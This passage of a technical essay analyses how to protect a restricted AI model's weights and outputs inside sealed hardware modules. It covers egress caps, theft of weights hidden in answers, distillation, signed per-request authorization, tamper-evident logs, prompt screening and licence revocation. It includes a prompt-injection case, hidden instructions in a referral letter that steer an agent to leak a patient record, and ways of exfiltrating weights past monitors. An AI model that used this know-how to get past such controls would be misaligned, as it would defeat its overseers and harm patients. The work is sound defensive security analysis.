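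If honest answers compress better, an owner can set a lower egress cap, which protects well against the theft of weights. It protects much less against distillation, because the intruder's answers compress just as well. The owner would have to lower the cap to about 5.7 kilobits per second to stretch the campaign of 16 million compressed answers to 49 days. Honest users and the intruder would then share about 3,800 tokens a second, so the egress cap would also be a usage limit, measured in bytes.

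### Hidden weights and genuine answers

An intruder who steals weights from a public service has a further difficulty, because a stream of raw numbers would look suspicious. They have to hide the weights in ordinary answers, for example by choosing between synonyms according to the next bits of the stolen file. Brown and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

T = Mc / (ENs)

A thief who hides the weights in the model's answers needs Mc/(NEs) days to steal them. M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction that remains after compression, N is the number of accounts receiving answers, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, and s is the fraction of those bits that can carry hidden data. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, the theft takes about 188 days, assuming c = 1/32, 200,000 accounts, ten pages of text per account per day and s = 0.1.

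Someone who wants to distil the model can use the same accounts openly. Together, the accounts receive a billion words a day, all of them useful for distillation. At 750 words per answer, collecting 16 million answers takes 12 days.

Defences against hidden data also don't detect distillation. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues have a separate trusted server recompute answers with the same random numbers and look for words that the model would probably not have chosen. On an open model with 30 billion weights, this cut the share of the output that could carry hidden data to below 0.5 percent. For a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, they estimate that the check would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from one day to more than 200. Answers collected for distillation pass the check because the model did write them.

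### Letting out only yes and no

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tested a much stricter limit. A small model drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model answers with ten bits, one per question, and the small model revises its draft. They propose that owners could confine their most capable model to such replies and let a weaker model write all the text. Sixteen million exchanges would then give an intruder only 20 megabytes.

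The small model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, got some questions wrong that the large one, Claude Opus, got right. Haiku then corrected 23.3 percent of those answers on grade-school mathematics and 7.9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. But most of this improvement came from the questions Haiku asked, since it still corrected 19.1 and 6.5 percent when it answered them itself. In the main experiments, Opus was also given the correct solution before it replied, which it wouldn't have in real use. An owner who adopted this limit would therefore give up most of the benefit of the large model. The limit would make sense only for a model too dangerous to release in any other way, and even then an intruder could ask whether a planned attack would work.

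### Limits from computing capacity

A cap on outgoing data may not slow an intruder if the hardware is slower than the cap. If one server generates 10,000 tokens a second, the campaign's 16 billion tokens would take about 18.5 days. The real speed depends on the model, the GPUs and how many requests the server handles at once. At 1,000 tokens a second the campaign would take 185 days, and at 100,000 it would take less than two. A cap of 1 megabit per second would allow 31,250 uncompressed tokens a second, about three times what a server running at 10,000 tokens a second can produce.

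The Redwood Research essay acknowledges that attackers could run the model where it is instead of stealing the weights. It calls this "considerably less bad" than losing the weights, but still a potentially huge problem, and suggests making it hard for attackers to continue such use undetected. A cap on outgoing bytes does almost nothing against such use, since a working software exploit may fit in one answer.

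### Making room for honest users

Any usage limit must be high enough for the model's intended users, and an intruder can use the model up to that limit. The protection the limit gives therefore depends mainly on how much use those users need.

A public service is the busiest case. The same essay cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated around 100 billion words a day, or about 133 billion tokens. The figure is old, and the leading services probably produce far more now. A limit 20 percent above Altman's figure would be 160 billion tokens a day, which would take about 185 servers at the assumed speed. An intruder who controlled all of them could collect 16 billion tokens in less than two and a half hours.

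An intruder with a single host is more plausible. The table compares one server of that service with the hospital's module. Each has a usage limit 20 percent above honest demand. The shorter times assume the intruder uses the whole limit and honest users get nothing, while the longer ones assume the intruder uses only what honest users leave.

| | One server of the public service | The hospital's module |
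|---|---|---|
| Honest use per day | 720 million tokens | 5 million tokens |
| Limit per day | 864 million tokens | 6 million tokens |
| 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens | 18.5 to 111 days | 7 to 44 years |
| 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens | 17 minutes to 1.7 hours | 1.7 to 10 days |
| 333 million tokens, the estimate for one simulated network takeover | 9 hours to 2.3 days | 56 to 333 days |
| One answer of 10,000 tokens | 1 to 6 seconds | 2.4 to 14 minutes |

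The public service gains very little from the limit. Its owner bought enough servers to meet demand, so a limit high enough to meet demand is close to the hardware's capacity. The hospital's server could process 864 million tokens a day, but the hospital needs only 5 million, so its limit reduces what an intruder can take by a factor of 144. A large distillation campaign becomes pointless, because the model would be obsolete long before the campaign finished. A small campaign, with as many answers as Jiang used, would still take less than two weeks.

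The limit only partly protects against the network takeover. In 49 days, an intruder who took the hospital's whole allowance could make nearly three attempts of 100 million tokens each, with about a 30 percent chance of success per attempt. An intruder who took only the allowance the hospital leaves unused couldn't finish one attempt in that time.

An intruder who uses the whole allowance also risks discovery, since doctors will complain when the model stops answering them. The intruder could delay the complaints by having a free open-weight model answer instead. This won't work on doctors whose computers have an encrypted connection to the sealed module, because the intruder can't forge answers on that connection. Encryption also stops the intruder from saving the doctors' conversations, which would use none of the allowance.

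A small organisation can still need a lot of tokens. If its programmers use AI agents, one agent might read and write as much in a day's work as an agent attacking a network. A limit high enough for the programming work would then also allow the attack. The owner could give programmers a larger allowance than everyone else, but the module would then have to identify the user making each request.

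Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider an even more demanding user, an AI laboratory that is close to automating its own research, where models would work around the clock. The laboratory can keep most of that work inside the enclave, and the draft suggests ways to reduce what leaves, such as removing the model's reasoning or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. These measures allow a very low egress limit, but the usage limit would still have to be enormous. An intruder inside the enclave could therefore have the model work for days on a problem of their own and then send out a plan of a few pages. At 1 megabit per second, the plan would leave the enclave in less than a second, though the intruder would still need to get it out of the laboratory's isolated network.

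## Authorizing requests, recording them and revoking access

A usage limit applies equally to a doctor and an intruder. To tell them apart, the module needs evidence about who is asking, and that evidence can't come from the host.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave the problem its name and described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into programs, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics in one of the company's own directories, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory, as the output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

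Every check had worked as intended. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to show which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

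A sealed module that accepts any well-formed request from its host has the same problem as Hardy's compiler. Its owner has allowed it to use the weights, and it uses them for whoever controls the host, much as Adobe's signing service signed whatever the build server sent. Hardy's solution also works here if each request carries its own authority. Hardy could rely on the operating system to stop programs from forging capabilities, but on a compromised host the intruder controls the operating system. The capability therefore has to be a digital signature that the module checks itself.

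### An authorized request, step by step

Suppose the hospital runs an authorization service on a separate machine, well away from the model's host. The model's owner signs a licence containing that service's public key, and the module accepts authorizations only from a service named in such a licence. A doctor's request then takes seven steps:

1. The doctor's computer sends the module a random number. The module returns an attestation containing that number, the measurements of its software and a public key that it created when it last started.
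2. The computer compares the measurements with a list of approved versions and stops if they don't match.
3. The computer creates a secret key for the reply. It then computes a digest of the prompt, the settings, the reply key and another random number, which stops anyone from guessing a short prompt from its digest.
4. The doctor logs in to the authorization service. The service signs the digest together with the permitted command, the module's public key, a serial number, a token limit and an expiry time five minutes ahead.
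5. The computer encrypts the prompt, the reply key and the authorization with the module's public key, and gives the result to the host.
6. The module decrypts the request, checks each part of the authorization, records the serial number as used and runs the model.
7. The module encrypts the answer with the reply key and includes the request's digest, so the computer knows which question the answer belongs to.

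Each part of the authorization blocks a particular attack:

| What an intruder on the host tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Writing a request of their own | It has no valid signature |
| Attaching a doctor's authorization to another prompt | The digest doesn't match |
| Sending a doctor's request twice | The module has already recorded the serial number |
| Saving a request for next month | The authorization has expired |
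| Sending a request to a second copy of the module | The authorization names another module's key |
| Using a permission to run the model for fine-tuning | The authorization names a different command |
| Replacing the answer | The intruder doesn't have the reply key |

The module only has to remember serial numbers until they expire. Even if all of a day's 5,000 requests arrived within five minutes, the list would take up only 80 kilobytes, at 16 bytes per serial number. Restarting the module erases the list but also replaces its key pair, so the module can't decrypt any request that the intruder recorded before the restart.

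The host can still delay requests, discard them or switch the module off. It can also observe the traffic pattern, which Cohere lists as a remaining risk in its own service. If the module sends its answer one token at a time, the size of each encrypted message may reveal the length of each word. The module can prevent this by sending batches of 50 tokens padded to a fixed size, though the doctor then waits slightly longer for each part. An intruder could also discard every answer and make the doctor ask again, which would waste the hospital's allowance but wouldn't let the intruder read the answers.

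The microcontroller design by Kiri and colleagues also returns a signed proof with each result, tying the output to the program and device that produced it. A third party can therefore check that the result came from the intended model without seeing private input such as a camera image. This could help the hospital if a pharmacy had to rely on a dose the model calculated.

### What existing designs check

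In the confidential inference system described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the client validates the attestation and encrypts the prompt so that only the protected environment can decrypt it. In a simpler variant, the service provider decrypts prompts and forwards them, so an intruder at the provider could read and write prompts.

Neither variant requires the module to refuse an intruder's request. Anyone can ask for an attestation and encrypt a prompt to the module. This omission is reasonable in a paper about keeping data and weights confidential, but anyone who builds such a system for a restricted model has to add an authorization check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against putting secrets in the software image, which anyone may inspect. The authorization check doesn't require any secrets there, because the module needs only a public key to check signatures.

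Apple has deployed a system, Private Cloud Compute, that controls who may send requests. It runs the larger models behind Apple's AI features on servers called nodes. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device encrypts each request so that only nodes whose software appears in a public log can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. Each request carries a single-use credential that shows the device is entitled to the service without identifying the user.

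Apple makes these credentials with blind signatures, which let a service sign something it can't see. In the RSA signature scheme, the service signs a number m by raising it to a secret power d and taking the remainder after division by a public number N. Anyone can verify the signature by raising it to a public power e and taking the remainder again, which gives back m. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but suppose N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and a device wants a signature on 5. The device picks a secret number, 2, multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, and sends the service the remainder, 7. The service computes 7⁷ and sends back the remainder, 28. The device divides this by its secret 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5. The service never saw the 5 or the 14, so it can't recognise the credential when the device uses it.

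*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a device uses these signatures in two stages. The device first proves to an identity service that it is eligible and receives a long-lived credential. It then uses this credential to get a batch of one-time credentials, through the relay, from another service, which limits how many it issues. A gateway checks the one-time credential before passing the encrypted request to a node. The node is supposed to check the long-lived credential too, which is inside the request.

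In tests, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, found that the checks were looser than Apple's documentation suggests. They could use a one-time credential between two and five times before it stopped working. The node also accepted a long-lived credential after they had replaced its signature with zeros. They found a likely reason in Apple's published code, in which the node verifies the signature but by default continues even if verification fails.

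An outsider needs a valid one-time credential to get past Apple's gateway, but the gateway is outside the sealed node, so an intruder who controlled it could probably send requests without one. Apple designed the system mainly to keep users' data private, and it does that unusually carefully. Its models are also available on any recent iPhone, so someone who ran them without permission would gain little except free computing. The owner of a restricted model should copy Apple's encryption but put the credential check inside the sealed node.

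Apple's credentials also aren't tied to what the user asks, so whoever holds one can use it for any prompt. European standards for remote signing are stricter. The provider keeps a customer's signing key in an HSM, and the customer approves each signature from a phone or computer. The approval ties together the customer's identity, the key and the document's digest. A tamper-protected module checks the approval before the HSM signs, so an intruder on the provider's servers can't use approval of a lease to sign a loan. Likewise, the digest in the doctor's authorization prevents an intruder from using it for a different prompt.

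Many HSMs also offer quorum approval for sensitive commands, which requires at least m of n people to agree. Typically, each person signs a description of the command with their own key, and the HSM counts the valid signatures. Suppose an intruder has a 10 percent chance of compromising any one approver. If the command needs three of five approvers, and the chances are independent, the intruder succeeds about 0.9 percent of the time. The group can still act when two members are away. The chances aren't independent if the approvers all read the request on the same compromised web page, as Bybit's signers did.

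| Design | What one approval covers | Where the check takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential inference, as described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic | No approval specified for individual requests | Not specified |
| Private Cloud Compute | One request with any content | Mainly at a gateway outside the node |
| The design by Kiri and colleagues | One run of the model by one user | Inside the device's trusted area |
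| European remote signing | One document | In a tamper-protected module |
| HSM quorum | One sensitive command | Inside the HSM |

### Which commands people should approve

People can't usefully approve individual prompts. Reading a million a day would take hundreds of full-time reviewers, and even excellent reviewers would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose 100 of the million prompts come from intruders, the rest are legitimate, and reviewers judge 99 percent of each kind correctly. They would flag 99 of the intruders' prompts and 9,999 legitimate ones, so someone would have to investigate about 10,000 cases a day, of which about 1 percent would be real.

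People who see too many approval requests also stop reading them. Zhou and colleagues studied a macOS warning that lets users decide whether a program may read stored credentials. On Apple's own support forum, the usual advice was to enter the password and click Allow, and some advice elsewhere was to click Always Allow. A doctor who had to approve every prompt on a second screen would soon approve them without reading them.

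People should therefore approve rules, and the module should apply them to each request. The hospital's managers can decide once a year that a doctor may use the model for patient letters, with an allowance of 40,000 tokens a day. With 500 staff, that means about two decisions per working day, compared with 5,000 requests.

| Command | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Answer one prompt | An automatic check of a single-use authorization |
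| Give an automated agent its own key and allowance | Approval by a named manager, renewed every month |
| Fine-tune the model or activate an adapter | Two people who confirm the file's digest |
| Raise the usage limit or add an authorization service | A quorum that includes the model's owner |
| Approve new software for the module | A quorum at the owner, with an entry in a public log |
| Suspend a user or stop the module | Any one authorized person |

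Stopping the module should be easier than starting it, because the hospital loses only some time if a stop is mistaken, while a day's delay in stopping lets an intruder keep getting answers for another day. An attacker could abuse the stop command to disrupt the hospital, but an intruder on the host can already do that by switching the module off.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues warns of "composition attacks", in which an intruder extracts data by combining operations that are each permitted. The wrap and decrypt commands on HSMs allowed such an attack. Thiergart and colleagues say today's AI chips have no way to prevent this. They mention a research design in which the chip attests to the whole sequence of tasks, so that a verifier can judge the sequence as well as each task. The alternative is to combine many operations into a few fixed programs and check those programs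 together. This needs no help from the chip's maker but is harder to build. The second option is appealing for an inference-only module, which needs very few commands anyway.

### Stolen credentials and compromised issuers

With these checks in place, an intruder on the host can't run the model without compromising something that can produce a valid authorization. A doctor's computer is the easiest target.

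Zhou and colleagues copied Apple's credentials from one Mac to another, and the second Mac could use the service even after Apple had blocked it for overuse. Apple counted the use against the first Mac. The long-lived credential remained valid for several days and could be exchanged for new one-time credentials each day. Each user's allowance was several million tokens a day. If a thief used all of it, the victim saw only a message that the service was unavailable, which most people would take for an outage.

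Apple confirmed the flaw and made the credentials harder to read in macOS 26.2. Zhou and colleagues consider this a partial fix and report that Apple is working on further patches. They recommend shortening the life of the long-lived credential from days to hours and, for a complete solution, tying credentials cryptographically to their rightful user.

The hospital could do this by keeping each doctor's login key in a security chip that never releases it. But the chip is also a sealed module in a host that the intruder may control. Malware on the doctor's computer can't copy the key, but it can send the chip login requests to approve with that key. If the chip requires a touch for each login, the malware can wait until the doctor touches it for another reason and use that touch to approve its own request.

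An intruder on one doctor's computer can still do much less than one on the model's host. If each doctor is allowed 40,000 tokens a day, the intruder could use at most about 2 million tokens in 49 days. An intruder who could use the module's whole allowance would get 297 million in that time. Getting that many through doctors' accounts would require compromising about 150 of them. The module has to enforce each doctor's allowance itself, because the authorization service might also be compromised.

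An intruder who takes over the authorization service can approve any request in any doctor's name. The hospital can keep the service's signing key in an HSM, but the Adobe case shows that this helps little if the software that uses the HSM is compromised. The remaining protection is the module's overall limit, which the owner sets and the hospital's service can't raise. The service should therefore have few functions and run on a dedicated machine.

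The doctor's computer also relies on whoever verifies the attestation. Cohere includes Intel's verification service among the things its customers must trust. If such a service approved a fake module, the doctor's computer would encrypt the prompt in a way that let the intruder read it. When Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in 2026, it used both Google's verification and independent attestation by DigiCert, a security company, according to InfoQ (2026). An intruder would presumably have to deceive both organisations.

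### The power to change the rules

The administrator who decides which software may receive the model's key has even more power. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account, adds themselves to the key service's policy and decrypts the weights. The attacker could instead make a less obvious edit to the policy, approving a version of the module's software that doesn't check authorizations. The weights would stay secret and attestation would succeed, but the module would answer requests from anyone.

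Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest running the key service on the model owner's own machine or inside the protected environment, where the cloud account can't change its policy. For particularly risky models, they also suggest keeping the service offline and connecting it only when a module has to load the weights. Keeping it offline suits the hospital, because its module might restart only once a month. A quorum should approve every change to the policy, and staff could make each connection in person, but after an overnight power cut the hospital would have to wait for someone to arrive.

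The people who build the module's software need similar scrutiny, because malicious code added during the build would be validly approved along with the rest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties separately compile the same source code and compare the results. If the owner, the hospital and a cloud provider all get identical files, an intruder would have had to tamper with all three builds or with the source code that everyone can read. Apple publishes its node software for inspection, but Dittmar and colleagues note that outsiders can't reproduce the builds. This makes it harder to check that the software matches the published source code.

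### Agents that hold valid authority

With automated agents, an attacker may not need to steal anything first. Suppose the hospital has an agent that reads referral letters, asks the sealed model to summarise them and books appointments. An attacker sends a letter with hidden instructions to look up another patient's record and email it to the attacker. If the model follows the instructions, the resulting requests all carry valid authorizations. The agent has become a confused deputy, using the hospital's authority to carry out the attacker's instructions.

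Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) advises organisations to assume that such attacks will happen. Because protected memory and attestation don't limit what a manipulated model does through interfaces it is allowed to use, the paper calls for a mediator, which is ordinary software outside the model that decides which actions to carry out. The model can only recommend an action. The mediator checks it against a fixed list, limits its details and frequency, and releases a password only for an approved action.

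The hospital's mediator could let the agent open only the record of the patient named in the referral and send messages only to addresses inside the hospital. The attack would then fail even if the model followed the hidden instructions. But the agent could still book the wrong appointment, since booking is part of its job. Microsoft acknowledges that a permitted action isn't always safe and wants independent approval for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences.

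The mediator should run inside the seal or on another machine, with its own key, because an intruder could switch off a mediator on the compromised host. The agent also needs a separate token allowance, because an agent that works all day may need far more tokens than a doctor does. The larger allowance makes the agent an attractive target, so its authorization should name the task and expire when the task ends.

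### Keeping a log inside the seal

Since an intruder can delete the host's logs, the module should create the entries itself and link them so that the owner notices if any are missing. For each new entry, it computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a digest function, and hᵢ₋₁ is the value for the previous entry. If someone changes entry 3, h₃ and every later value change. The module signs the latest value and its number, so the host can store the entries but can't change them without the owner finding out.

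The intruder could still delete the most recent entries and show the owner an older signed value. To prevent this, the module should send the owner its latest signed value every hour, and the owner needs to treat a missing report as an alarm. If the owner refills the module's token allowance only after receiving the report, an intruder who blocks the reports soon runs out of tokens.

A log entry needs only the time, the user, the serial number, the command and the number of tokens. At 100 bytes per entry, 5,000 requests a day take up half a megabyte. The hospital can use the log to detect misuse even if it contains no prompts. If a doctor's computer counts 40 requests in a week and the module's log shows 400 under that doctor's name, someone else is probably using the account. Malware on the doctor's computer could falsify its count, so the hospital should also look for requests made under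 the doctor's name while the doctor was on holiday.

Apple avoids records like this. According to Apple, nodes have no general-purpose logging, delete each request after answering it and release only predefined metrics. The public log covers the software that nodes run, not the requests they receive. This protects users from curious employees, but it also makes thieves harder to identify. Zhou and colleagues point out that even if Apple noticed someone misusing stolen credentials, it would have no information about who it was.

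A compromise is to log a pseudonym. Apple's long-lived credential could serve as one, since every request includes it inside the encryption. Dittmar and colleagues explain that Apple included the credential so that Apple could act against abuse later, though Apple says it doesn't yet. A module could count the requests made under each pseudonym and block any pseudonym with suspicious activity, without learning whose it was. However, anyone who could read the module's memory could link a user's requests. This is a small drawback for the hospital, since its own authorization service already identifies who made each request.

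### Screening prompts that nobody can read

A log without prompts shows how much someone used the model, but not what for. A doctor asking about drug interactions and someone using a doctor's account to get help breaking into a network could leave identical entries. The owner of a model with dangerous abilities will want to tell these uses apart, but the prompts may contain patients' records, which the hospital has a duty to keep private.

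The owner can put a classifier inside the seal to screen prompts and answers and release only its verdicts. The module could refuse any request the classifier flags and suspend the user after, say, ten refusals in a day. Suspension would make it harder for someone with stolen credentials to keep rewording a request until it succeeds.

The classifier needs computing power and protected memory. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use, so a classifier with 8 billion weights would add about 10 percent to the computation of a model that uses 80 billion for each token. The classifier also adds code to the sealed environment, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that any unnecessary software there gives attackers more to exploit. Updating the classifier changes the module's measurements, so every update needs a new approval, even if the owner wants to block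 a new attack the same day.

False alarms are harder to correct when nobody can read the prompt. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5 percent of 5,000 daily requests, it will refuse 25 legitimate requests a day, and a toxicologist who asks about poisons will be refused more often than most users. The module could encrypt flagged prompts to two reviewers at the hospital, who already have a duty of confidentiality, and tell users that it does so. It should also limit how many prompts it releases each day, because otherwise anyone who could change the classifier could make it flag everything and read every patient's letter.

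A classifier that judges one prompt at a time can't recognise distillation, which is visible only in the pattern across many prompts. The module can keep statistics on how many similar prompts each user sends. But if a service runs the model on 100 modules, an intruder can spread the prompts over all of them. The modules would then have to share their statistics over encrypted connections.

Whether to screen requests depends on the model. Apple's choice of strict privacy is sensible for a model that rewrites emails, because misuse does little damage. But if a model can find and exploit software flaws, screening inside the seal is worth the extra computation and the occasional refusal, even though some harmful requests will still get through.

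### Revoking access

An intruder who controls the host can block any stop command sent to the module, so revocation should take effect without one. The owner gives the module a licence that expires after a short time L and keeps renewing it. To revoke access, the owner stops renewing the licence, and the module erases the weights from its memory when it expires. Microsoft similarly describes key release as a renewable lease that ends when the module's latest evidence no longer matches the approved state.

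Withdrawing the key at the key service isn't enough by itself, because a running module has already decrypted the weights and doesn't need the key again until it restarts. With the token bucket from the hospital's module, an intruder who can still get requests accepted can use at most

B + rL

tokens after the last renewal. B is 3 million tokens and r is 250,000 an hour. A licence that lasts a day leaves the intruder up to 9 million tokens, and one that lasts an hour leaves 3.25 million. The hourly licence has the drawback that the hospital loses the model whenever its connection to the owner fails for more than an hour. For a restricted model, that is probably a fair trade.

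Some deployments, such as a ship or an isolated factory, have no regular connection. Microsoft warns that they can't rely on live revocation and have to enforce their rules locally. If a ship with the hospital's limits needed a 30-day licence, an intruder could use up to 183 million tokens before the licence expired. The owner of a dangerous model would do better to set a much lower limit for the ship or give it a weaker model.

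The owner usually doesn't have to shut everything down:

| What the owner or hospital withdraws | What stops | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor's login | New authorizations at once, and existing ones within five minutes | Nobody |
| The authorization service's key | Every request approved by that service, once the current licence expires | All the hospital's users, until the owner licenses a new service |
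| Approval of one software version | Every module running it, once its licence expires | Every customer who hasn't updated |
| The hospital's licence | The whole module, once the licence expires | The whole hospital |

Users of Apple's service can't withdraw a stolen credential themselves. Zhou and colleagues found that the credentials contain no expiry date and stop working only when the key that signed them expires. Apple can block a particular credential, according to Dittmar and colleagues, but it would first have to learn of the theft. The hospital design's five-minute authorizations avoid most of this problem, because there is little to revoke once the doctor can no longer log in.

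When researchers find a flaw in a sealed environment, the owner releases a corrected version, but an intruder may have kept the old one. If the key service still accepts the old version, the intruder can start it, let it load the weights and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The owner prevents it by removing each retired version from the list of software that may receive the key. Intruders may also have copied the encrypted weights, hoping to get the key or break the encryption years later. Revocation can't delete those copies, but they remain useless as long as the key stays secret.

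### What the intruder keeps

Revoking access doesn't take back answers or student models, or repair networks that the intruder has broken into. But if the owner knows what an answer contained, they can sometimes make it useless. For example, a developer can fix flaws in a hospital's software that the intruder asked about, and a user can change a password that appeared in an answer.

A log of serial numbers and token counts doesn't show whom to warn. It can show that the intruder received ten answers rather than ten million, which helps the owner judge whether the intruder is likely to have trained a student model on them. The module could therefore also keep an encrypted archive of prompts and answers, which at least three of five trustees would have to agree to open. It could use a new key each day and have the trustees destroy each key after 60 days, which would cover an intrusion as long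 as the one at Adobe. A copy of the archive would have to go to another machine, because the intruder could delete the one on the host.

The archive would also contain two months of patients' letters. Three dishonest trustees could read them all, and a court might order the trustees to open the archive. A hospital could reasonably refuse to keep such an archive for an ordinary model. There is a stronger reason to keep one for a model that can break into networks, because a developer who learns of a flaw within days might fix it before the intruder uses it. The archive is much less useful against a student model, which keeps working even if the owner knows every answer it was trained on.
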